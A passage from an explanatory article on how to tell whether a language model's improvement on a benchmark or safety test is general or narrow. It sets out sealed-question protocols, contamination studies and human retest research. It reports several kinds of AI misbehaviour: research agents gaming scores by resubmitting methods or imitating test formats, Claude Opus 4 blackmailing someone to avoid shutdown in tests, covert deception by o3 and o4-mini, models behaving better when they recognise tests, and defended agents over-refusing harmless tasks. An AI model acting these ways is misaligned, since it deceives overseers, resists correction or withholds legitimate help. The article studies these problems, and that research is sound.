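| NP-complete problems | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

The same program still solves the problems, so they did not get formally harder. But accuracy on one type of P problem fell from 99% to about 47%. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that models had relied on recognising textbook phrasing, especially for the P problems.

But the rewritten problems, which average 378 words, are harder to read. Some state their limits indirectly, some include constraints that have no effect, and others make an easy problem seem to need advanced methods. Three student programmers reviewed 480 rewrites and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful to the original. They checked only whether the task was the same and didn't try to solve the problems, so nobody knows how much the rewriting would lower a human programmer's score.

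The models' errors may also have causes other than familiarity with the original problems. On the NP-complete problems, 44% of failed test cases were crashes. Nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code, and many others came from misreading the input format. A long and confusing problem statement could contribute to such errors even if the model had never seen the original. Similarly, Sayeedi and colleagues cite the largest drop from GSM-Symbolic, where a single irrelevant clause cut accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 65%, but such a clause could distract a model even on unfamiliar problems.

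Models differed widely, which the average drop does not show. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the P problems across all stages of rewriting, so the new wording can have lowered its score by no more than about six points on average. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, solved 16.4%. The strongest current models can therefore solve most of these easier problems in unfamiliar wording, although GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 68.4% of the NP-complete problems.

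### When there is little or no gap

A small gap can also be misleading, because the training data may contain reworded equivalents of the test questions. Developers usually filter out test questions by looking for matching strings of words, which misses these equivalents. Researchers call this "soft" contamination. In 2026, researchers looked for it in the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They searched 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, and found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from CodeForces. A language model made most of the judgements of equivalence, and the researchers checked 190 by hand.

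The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or reworded equivalents of half the questions in a benchmark, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, tests multi-step reasoning about stories.

| Benchmark and training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
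| MuSR, reworded equivalents | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Before this training, the model had scored 66.0% on MuSR and 28.3% on the related mystery-solving benchmark. Afterwards, its score on the related benchmark had barely changed, and there was no gap between its scores on the two halves of MuSR. Comparing only those halves could have suggested that the model had become better at reasoning about stories. New questions that copy a benchmark's style too closely can therefore fail to show that an improvement is narrow.

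The MBPP results were different. Exact copies produced a 14-point gap between the halves, while reworded equivalents produced almost none and raised the score on the related benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%. The researchers suggest that their reworded exercises were varied enough to require some generalisation. On a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, reworded equivalents hardly improved performance, and heavily altered ones made it worse.

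In a more realistic test, the researchers put MuSR equivalents into 5% of a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. Scores on questions with no equivalent in that set still rose by 13 to 19 points.

### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Researchers also compare a model's performance on questions published before and after its training data ended. If the model does better on the earlier questions, they often infer that it saw them in training. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference with 1,643 questions that a language model wrote from results in mathematics and physics papers published from May 2023 to June 2025. Each question required more than five steps of reasoning.

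Eight models showed no general drop after their cutoff dates. On average, they scored 2.2 points higher on questions from later papers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). Zhang and colleagues then removed key terms from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. Accuracy on this task fell after the cutoff, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier benchmark, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

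The researchers conclude that rewriting made the source material hard for the models to recognise. They found a similar effect with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems labelled by release date. Models had done worse on problems released after their training cutoffs, but this decline disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing the solutions.

One explanation is that the models remembered the wording of the papers but gained little from it when they had to reason about the results. If so, the lack of a drop suggests that memory didn't inflate scores on the reasoning questions, but it doesn't show that the papers were missing from the training data. The small rise can't come from memory, since the models hadn't seen the later papers. The later questions may have been easier, which could hide a small effect of contamination. Zhang and colleagues therefore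 advise against relying on comparisons by date to test for contamination.

### Familiarity does not reveal intent

Even a well-controlled gap doesn't show whether a developer trained on the known questions deliberately or by accident. Similar questions can also appear in training data without copying, because many people write the same exercises independently. One Olmo 3 training document contains code to flatten a nested list, which is also a task in MBPP.

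The researchers who searched Olmo 3's training data found exact copies of 70% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results. The copies were in the set used for reinforcement learning. Access to the data still doesn't reveal whether anyone put the questions there deliberately or even noticed them.

Deliberate training may also leave no gap between scores on known questions and new variants. Training a model on hundreds of varied riddles might raise its scores on old and new riddles equally, while training on an accidental copy of one famous riddle could leave a large gap. To link a gap to a particular update, researchers would need scores on both sets of questions from before and after it.

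## Safety tests whose failures are used for training

A chatbot that has learned the answer to one letter-counting question but still miscounts other words does little harm. A similarly narrow fix to a safety failure is more serious, because developers use safety tests to judge whether a model is fit for release. The fix can leave a dangerous behaviour in place and remove the evidence of it. Training on safety failures is becoming partly automated. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes other models to reduce political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other failures.

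A model can pass a safety test and still misbehave elsewhere for two reasons. Retraining may have fixed its behaviour only in situations like those it trained on, whether or not anyone is testing it. Or the model may recognise tests and behave better during them. New test scenarios can expose a narrow fix, but a model that recognises tests may recognise the new ones too.

### An automated search for fixes

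*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies whether AI agents can find training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. An agent proposed a training method, and a monitor rejected it if the code used test data or copied a stronger model.
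2. The agent trained a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes.
3. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests.
4. The agents saw the score and used it to choose their next methods.

The agents knew which tests they were trying to improve but never saw the questions. They could still fit their methods to the tests through the scores, so the researchers made this harder. For each test they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

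gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They then took the geometric mean across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also discarded methods that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The researchers checked the results in three ways. First, they hid one test for each failure from the agents. This test measured the same behaviour in a different setting. The hidden test for power seeking, for example, used a new set of text-adventure games. Second, they ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. Third, they applied the methods to larger models.

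On the hidden tests, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and results on the Petri audits improved for almost every failure. The researchers did not use Petri to choose the methods, so this is good evidence that training against safety tests can produce improvements beyond those tests.

The improvements outside the tests were not always large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. In the Petri audit, Chen and colleagues' method for deception lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, where 1 is best. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and Petri's scoring is strict because it rates the worst moment of a conversation, but a model that scores 5.7 can still be quite deceptive.

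Past a certain point, better test scores also brought little improvement in the audits. For deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. One possible explanation is that the later gains were increasingly specific to the tests. But the researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they note that such small models may have been close to their limit.

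In one case, the researchers repeated the search for sycophancy but accepted only methods that a judge rated as surprising. The new winner scored higher than the original winner on the tests the agents were optimising for, but it did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

A further experiment was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The retrained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, the 65% is weaker evidence of general improvement than the audits in the main experiments.

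### One test or several

The results were very different when the agents had only one test to improve. One team worked on a single prompt-injection test and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection test and widened it by 11.9% on a third, neither of which the team had used.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with three teams of eight agents. Each team worked on a different test of whether a model refuses disguised harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three teams' own tests. They then ran each team's winning method on three refusal tests that the team had not been optimising for. For every team, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

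This is an almost pure example of training away, even though no agent saw any test questions. Using several tests at once seems to have been the deciding factor in the main experiments, because a trick that works on one test rarely works on all of them. In earlier experiments on language tasks, fixes were likewise broader when the training examples were more varied.

A monitor found that the agents had also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a test's format. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that got lucky, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. The researchers excluded all 39.

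### Training on prompts that resemble the test

Anthropic has a test of "agentic misalignment" in which a model acting as an agent can, for instance, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

To find out what kind of training improves alignment generally, Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its own safety tests. The model's rate of misalignment on that test fell, but its results on a separate, held-out alignment assessment did not improve.

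Training data that was less similar to the test worked better. Anthropic wrote examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the test the model itself faces the dilemma. These examples produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an older version of the held-out assessment. In another experiment, Anthropic added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to existing training environments. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, but misalignment on the test still fell substantially.

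The released models' perfect scores may therefore reflect more than a narrow fix, and Anthropic also reports continued improvement on other behaviours in its automated assessment. Both results are Anthropic's measurements of its own models, and a perfect score covers only the behaviour being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These are different kinds of failure from blackmail, so they don't show that the blackmail fix was narrow.

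Developers have also tried to shape a model's values in a training stage before fine-tuning, so that the fine-tuning generalises better. Anthropic gave two models different written specifications of their values at this stage, then fine-tuned both on identical examples about cheese preferences. Each model then expressed the values in its own specification when asked about unrelated subjects such as art and transport. In a more realistic experiment, adding this stage allowed fine-tuning on simple, one-question conversations to improve behaviour in complex agent tests.

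OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training models on either aligned or misaligned documents. The choice of documents affected behaviour in situations close to the training data. In ordinary chat tests, both kinds raised alignment scores by similar amounts, so the values in the documents can't explain the rise. In agent tests, neither kind had a detectable effect. Anthropic found that its extra stage generalised better when combined with targeted fine-tuning, which may partly explain the different results.

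### Attack types left out of training

A model that screens security alerts can make the dangerous mistake of dismissing a real attack as harmless. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on alerts from a simulated company network. He left ten attack types out of the training data, then compared the model's mistakes on those types with its mistakes on the types it had been trained on.

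| Model | Familiar attacks dismissed | Held-out attacks dismissed | False alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 83% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 13.5–33.5% | 43.4–85.5% | 94.3–98.7% |

After one pass, the model dismissed held-out attacks more than three times as often as familiar ones. Anyone who tested it only on familiar types would have greatly underestimated the danger. But most of the improvement did carry over. The untrained model dismissed nearly everything, including all the held-out attacks, so one pass reduced mistakes by about 72 percentage points on familiar types and 64 on held-out ones. (The 83% for the untrained model follows from Canale's counts for the full set of test alerts.)

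The held-out figure also depends heavily on one attack type, which accounts for 56 of the 83 held-out alerts. After one pass, the model dismissed 25 of those 56 and 5 of the other 27. After two passes, it dismissed 10 of the 56 and 1 of the other 27. How well the training appears to generalise therefore depends on which attacks the test contains.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse on both kinds of attack in all six runs. Canale hypothesizes that the reward encouraged it to dismiss alerts. Leaving aside a smaller reward for citing evidence, the model earned 1 point for dismissing a false alarm and lost 1 for dismissing an attack. Sending an alert to a human earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was a false alarm. If the probability of an attack is p, dismissing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it to a human earns 0.5p, so dismissing earns more whenever p is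 below 0.4. A model would probably be least certain about attacks of unfamiliar types. Increasing the penalty fivefold gave mixed results. In a separate experiment that trained on all the attack types, a single run of reinforcement learning reduced the share of attacks dismissed from 26.9% to 15.6%.

Fixes that don't involve training a language model can be narrow too. Canale adjusted a set of detection rules to 16 types of attack and then wrote attacks of ten new types. The adjusted rules detected 85% of attacks of the original types but only 22% of attacks of the new types.

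### The cost of refusing too much

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In the single-test experiments by Chen and colleagues, a separate check rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on one test and 95.2% on another, while the accepted methods closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

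The same thing happened when agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but refused too often, while the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check on refusals. More than half of the highest apparent gain therefore depended on making the model less helpful.

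Such checks can miss smaller declines in performance. All ten methods that the researchers reported from their main experiments lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops might be due to chance, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods do make models worse at following instructions.

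In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured the side effects of training agents to resist prompt injection. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are methods for this kind of training. Li and Zhao ran models with and without the training on 97 harmless tasks that required software tools. They also compiled 289 attack texts and 61 harmless technical texts that use security vocabulary.

| Model | Valid first step | Harmless tasks completed | Attack texts refused | Harmless texts refused |
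|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Li and Zhao conclude that the defended models had learned surface cues, such as words that often appear in attacks, instead of recognising what makes a text dangerous. The refusals of harmless technical texts support this, as does the uneven performance of Meta SecAlign, which let through 53.4% of one category of attack and 2.8% of another. SecAlign on Llama 3 fits the explanation less well, because its failure rate varied by only 8 percentage points between categories, no more than the undefended model's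 did.

Surface cues in outside material can't explain the failures at the first step, because the agents had not yet read any outside material. Agents trained with StruQ mostly produced commands that the software couldn't interpret, and those trained with SecAlign mostly refused to use their tools. These failures look like general damage from the training. Some were recoverable, since Llama 3 with StruQ usually failed at the first step but still completed 80.4% of the tasks.

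The low rates for attacks also need careful interpretation. Li and Zhao counted only refusals as successes, so a model that ignored a malicious instruction and continued with the user's task would have counted as a failure. They also wrote the attack texts to expose reliance on keywords, so the rates don't measure how well the defences perform against typical attacks.

Meta SecAlign shows that the damage isn't inevitable. It completed only one percentage point fewer tasks than undefended Llama 3, though Llama 3 is older than the model it protects. Its refusal rates are harder to compare with the others. A rate of 0.2% is impossible with 61 harmless texts, so the researchers must have used a different set.

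### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to distinguish real improvement in a model's behaviour from the model recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. The researchers measured it through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

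Researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios. Other researchers had built these evaluations independently, using different methods and kinds of task, so that the tests would not resemble the training.

| | Before training | After training |
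|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Deception fell roughly thirtyfold in unfamiliar scenarios, which is strong evidence that the fix wasn't confined to the training examples. The last row comes from an internal OpenAI test using conversations that represent real use, in which a model might claim to have fixed code when it hadn't. Deception fell by only about half in this test. OpenAI cautions that the test uses a different method, so the reductions aren't directly comparable, and that it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

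The models may have taken fewer covert actions after the training partly because they recognised the tests. They more often showed awareness that someone was evaluating them. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Because awareness of a test makes these models behave better, some of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions may disappear in real use, though OpenAI does not estimate how much.

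Recognition is unlikely to explain everything, because deception still fell by more than half in the realistic chats, where a model presumably has less reason to suspect a test. But the editing experiments could only change thoughts that the models had written down, so they can't measure the effect of unwritten recognition.

Models' ability to recognize tests also complicates comparisons between successive versions of a model. OpenAI found that evaluation awareness also increased during ordinary reinforcement learning that was aimed at capabilities and unrelated to scheming. A newer model could therefore score better on a safety test without any safety training, because it is better at noticing tests. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that published benchmarks add to the problem, since a model that reasons well could learn from them which failures people look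 for. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

Developers can at least reject training methods that make a model show more signs of recognising tests. In their week-long searches, Chen and colleagues had a judge rate each audit conversation from 1, if the model showed no sign of recognising a test, to 10, if it said so unprompted. The two untrained models averaged 1.000 and 1.002, and a method failed if it clearly raised the rating. A method could still pass if the model recognised the audit but gave no sign of it.

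## How to tell a narrow fix from a general improvement

Outsiders couldn't tell what had changed when ChatGPT learned to count the r's in "strawberry", because they had no record of how earlier versions did on similar questions that OpenAI had never seen. A tester who writes such questions before publishing anything can measure how broadly a fix applies, even without access to the model's weights or training data.

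### A randomised test with sealed questions

1. Write a family of questions that need the same skill, and have other people check the answers.
2. Run the old model on every question. To test the repair of known failures, keep only the questions it gets wrong.
3. Assign each question at random to an exposed group or a sealed group.
4. Run the old model on both groups again, several times, and record its scores.
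5. Publish the exposed group with its answers, or send it to the developer. Keep the sealed group private.
6. After the update, run the new model on both groups with the same settings and number of runs.

Step 4 needs new runs because a model will, by chance, pass some questions it failed before. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences. Adding a calculator, improving the system prompt or using a generally stronger model should therefore raise both scores about equally, and any extra rise in the exposed group probably comes from the exposure.

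The tester then calculates three quantities, using formulas adapted from difference in differences, a standard statistical method. The formulas don't come from a published protocol for AI models.

exposed gain = exposed score after the update − exposed score before it

sealed gain = sealed score after the update − sealed score before it

excess gain = exposed gain − sealed gain

The excess gain estimates how much the model benefited from having those particular questions available. The sealed gain is harder to interpret because it combines what the model learned from the exposed questions with progress it would have made anyway. To separate the two, a tester can write several families of questions and publish questions from a random half of them. Gains in the unpublished families show how much the model would have improved anyway.

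Testing a hosted chatbot sends the sealed questions, though not the answers, to the company that runs it, so a cautious tester can hold some back until after the update. Even without scores from before the update, the difference between the groups' scores afterward is a fair estimate of the excess gain, because the questions were assigned to the groups at random.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a tester writes 200 questions like the one about loaves in an oven, where a chatbot mistakenly adds up times that overlap. The tester publishes 100 of them and runs each of the 200 ten times before the update and ten times after.

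| Group | Before | After | Gain | Standard deviation of gains between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 12% | 81% | 69 points | 35 points |
| Sealed | 11% | 42% | 31 points | 40 points |

The excess gain is 38 points, with a standard error of √(35²/100 + 40²/100), or about 5.3 points. The 95% confidence interval is 38 ± 1.96 × 5.3, or 28 to 48 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model also improved by 31 ± 8 points on questions it had never seen.

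This calculation counts each question, not each run, as one observation. Running a question ten times shows how reliably the model answers it, but not how the model answers other questions. If ten questions share a template, the tester should assign them all to the same group and count them as one observation.

If gains have a standard deviation of σ in both groups, the number of questions needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an excess gain of δ is about

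n = 15.7σ²/δ².

If σ is 40 points, each group needs about 63 questions to detect an excess gain of 20 points, 250 for 10 points and 1,000 for 5 points. A test with 20 questions per group can reliably detect only an excess gain of about 35 points or more, which is enough to catch a model that memorised the answers but not to tell a slightly narrow fix from a fully general one.

Showing that a fix is general takes more questions. A confidence interval from −12 to 15 points includes both zero and a substantial excess gain. The tester should decide in advance what gap is small enough to ignore, say 10 points in either direction, and call the gains equal only if the whole interval falls within that range. If the true excess gain is zero and σ is 40 points, about 340 questions per group give an 80% chance that the interval will fall within it.

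### What the patterns mean

A narrow template can raise both groups' scores equally, so the tester also needs sealed questions that look similar but have the opposite answer, and a different task that requires the same skill.

| Exposed | Sealed | Sealed, opposite answer | Different task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | No gain | Steady | Steady | Memorised answers, or a web search that finds them |
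| Large gain | Large gain | Falls | Steady | Narrow template |
| Large gain | Large gain | Steady or rises | Rises | General improvement |
| Large gain | Smaller gain | Steady | Steady | Unclear |
| Large gain | Large gain | Steady | Steady | Unclear |

The worked example could belong in the fourth row. The model may have memorised some answers and partly learned the skill, or it may have learned a template that fits only some of the sealed questions. Looking at individual questions can help distinguish the two. For instance, a template is more likely if nearly all the sealed questions on which the model improved mention an oven.

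In the last row, the model may have learned a rule that handles both kinds of answer but only in this type of question, or it may have the skill but find the different task hard for other reasons. A leak of the sealed questions or training on close equivalents would also raise both groups' scores, so an excess gain near zero is weaker evidence than a large one.

### Sealed questions at increasing distances

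The tester can prepare several sealed groups instead of one, each differing more from the published questions than the last. The invented results below continue the example. The "new story" row uses the randomly sealed questions, since each has its own story.

| Type of question | Example | Before | After | Share of exposed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Six loaves bake in 40 minutes. How long do twelve take if they all fit in the oven? | 12% | 81% | 100% |
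| Reworded | An oven has room for a dozen loaves and bakes half a dozen in 40 minutes. How long does a full batch take? | 12% | 75% | 91% |
| New numbers | Four loaves bake in 35 minutes. How long do sixteen take if they all fit? | 12% | 58% | 67% |
| New story | Three towels dry on a line in two hours. How long do nine take if there is room for them all? | 11% | 42% | 45% |
| Different task | Find the mistake in a dinner plan that adds up the times of dishes cooking side by side. | 30% | 34% | 6% |

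This model still improved considerably on new stories, so the update taught it more than a list of answers. But it hardly improved at checking the dinner plan, so a developer would be overstating the result by announcing that the model now understood overlapping events.

Gains are a better guide than final scores, because the types of question may differ in difficulty. They aren't perfect, because a model that starts at 30% has less room to improve than one that starts at 12%. Chen and colleagues adjusted for this in their safety experiments by dividing each gain by the largest possible gain.

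No single row marks where "the same skill" ends, partly because people can describe the skill in several ways. The chatbot's mistake with the loaves could be a failure to notice that events overlap, or a general assumption that twice as much takes twice as long. A model that stopped making that assumption would do better on the towels but not necessarily on the dinner plan.

Test questions that are further from the published ones share fewer cues that a model can exploit, but they also require additional abilities, so a model may fail them even though it has learned the skill. The same trade-off arises in *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience of business tasks. If its training tasks demonstrated the test procedure directly, an improvement might only reflect reuse of a template. If the training and test tasks were unrelated, a lack of improvement would prove nothing,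 because the training would have offered nothing to transfer.

The benchmark spreads simple rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks set in the same business. It also specifies which parts of each test depend on something in the training, and what changes between the two. Chatbot testers can do something similar by writing down, before the update, which types of question a general fix should improve.

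### Searching the training data, or retraining without the questions

Someone with access to the training data can check whether the exposed questions are in it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks. It searched full problem statements, instead of summaries, for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

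Searching a model's training data for a test question can confirm that the model had access to it, but can't easily rule that out, because reworded versions are hard to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a model can also learn about a benchmark from other datasets derived from it. Even a confirmed match doesn't show what the model learned from the question.

A developer can answer that question by training two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the exposed questions and one without. The difference between the copies' scores on the sealed questions shows how much the training on exposed questions carried over, which a randomised test of a single family can't isolate. The developer should repeat the comparison several times, because training involves chance. Repeating all of a large model's training would cost far too much, but if the questions entered only in a final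 round of fine-tuning, only that round needs repeating. Outsiders can try something similar on a model with public weights by fine-tuning the old version on the exposed questions, as Liu and colleagues did with challenge sets, and checking whether the same pattern of gains appears.

### Giving every model the same practice

A model can also have an advantage because it has practised a type of question, even if its training data contain none of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't regard it as malpractice. They assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent it, so they propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. They compare training on the test task to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage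 at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than forbidding it.

They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same computing power. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or about 600,000 mathematics examples, and estimated θ again.

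| Comparison | Gap before equal training | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The researchers gave copies of the older models practice on the task, which created a gap much like the one between newer and older models. Equal training then removed the gap they had created.

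Another experiment suggests that the newer models hadn't simply memorised MMLU. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Under this method, newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models outscored older ones by 11 to 12 points. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

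The same method could help evaluate an update. A tester would give the old and updated models identical practice on the relevant type of question, then test both on sealed questions. If the updated model's lead disappeared, the update probably taught it little that the old model couldn't learn from the same practice.

However, practice can teach a model new skills, not only the format of a test. A model might learn some mathematics from 600,000 examples, and equal training would then hide a real difference between the models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) partly addresses this problem with a version of the method that needs only one question with a known answer. It first uses reinforcement learning on that question to teach the model the format, then trains the model on the test questions without their answers, rewarding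 whichever answer the model gives most often. This gives the model almost no new information about what is correct, so a large improvement suggests that it already had much of the necessary ability.

In published results, fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math led the original by an average of 27 points on mathematics tests. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept a consistent lead. A lead that remains after this training is therefore good evidence of more than familiarity with the test.

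Wang and Heckel also found that when researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to provide the practice, one model's accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16% across four different sets of 1,000 training examples. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1% when they changed the single starting question. The method took 6.6 times as long as running the test, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. But it doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one. It also trains on the test questions, so anyone who used it through a company's fine-tuning service would give that company the sealed questions.

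Unlike an ordinary test, equal practice measures what Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, describe as a model's potential after adaptation. Most people use a chatbot without adapting it, so an update that only makes the model better at a familiar type of question may still be useful to them.

They applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how closely the benchmarks agreed in ranking the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 without equal practice to 0.76 with it, as one would expect if unequal practice had been distorting the scores.

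### What coaching does to human test scores

Education researchers have compared familiar tests with unfamiliar ones for decades. In 1991, they gave random samples of pupils in a large American school district independent tests in the subjects they were usually tested on, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) reported in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* that the pupils appeared to know much less on the independent tests. A critic points out in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the study named neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard to check.

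A score can also become a worse predictor of performance elsewhere. Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, studied candidates who took admission tests more than once. Scores on a cognitive ability test rose by about half a standard deviation on the second attempt. But candidates who reached a given score on their second attempt later performed worse than those who reached it on their first.

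Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, analyzed results from 941 candidates. Retest scores depended less on g, the general ability that helps people do well across different mental tests, and more on memory than first-test scores did. They also no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict.

Repeating a test doesn't always have this effect. In the 2005 study, second attempts at a knowledge test predicted performance better than first attempts, perhaps because candidates had studied the subject in between, which would be the human equivalent of a general improvement.

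Coaching can also have only a small effect on a test's correlation with general ability, or g. Fodor supports his claim that coaching makes IQ tests less predictive with a 2001 study by te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve, whose title says that practice and coaching leave "quite a lot of g". According to a review quoted in the forum post *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, the tests' correlation with g in that study fell only from 0.53 to 0.49 after various kinds of preparation. In another study, it fell from 0.46 to 0.39 after nine hours of practice. These correlations don't measure predictive accuracy directly, but they suggest that a coached score can still contain much of the original information.

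The research on human tests suggests another check on an updated model. A tester can find a model that scored the same without access to the published questions, then give both models independent work that requires the skill, such as planning real kitchen schedules. If the updated model does clearly worse, its test score overstates its ability, just as a second-attempt score did for the candidates in 2005. Two models could differ for many other reasons, so the tester would need several comparison models.

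## Ways to keep adversarial tests informative

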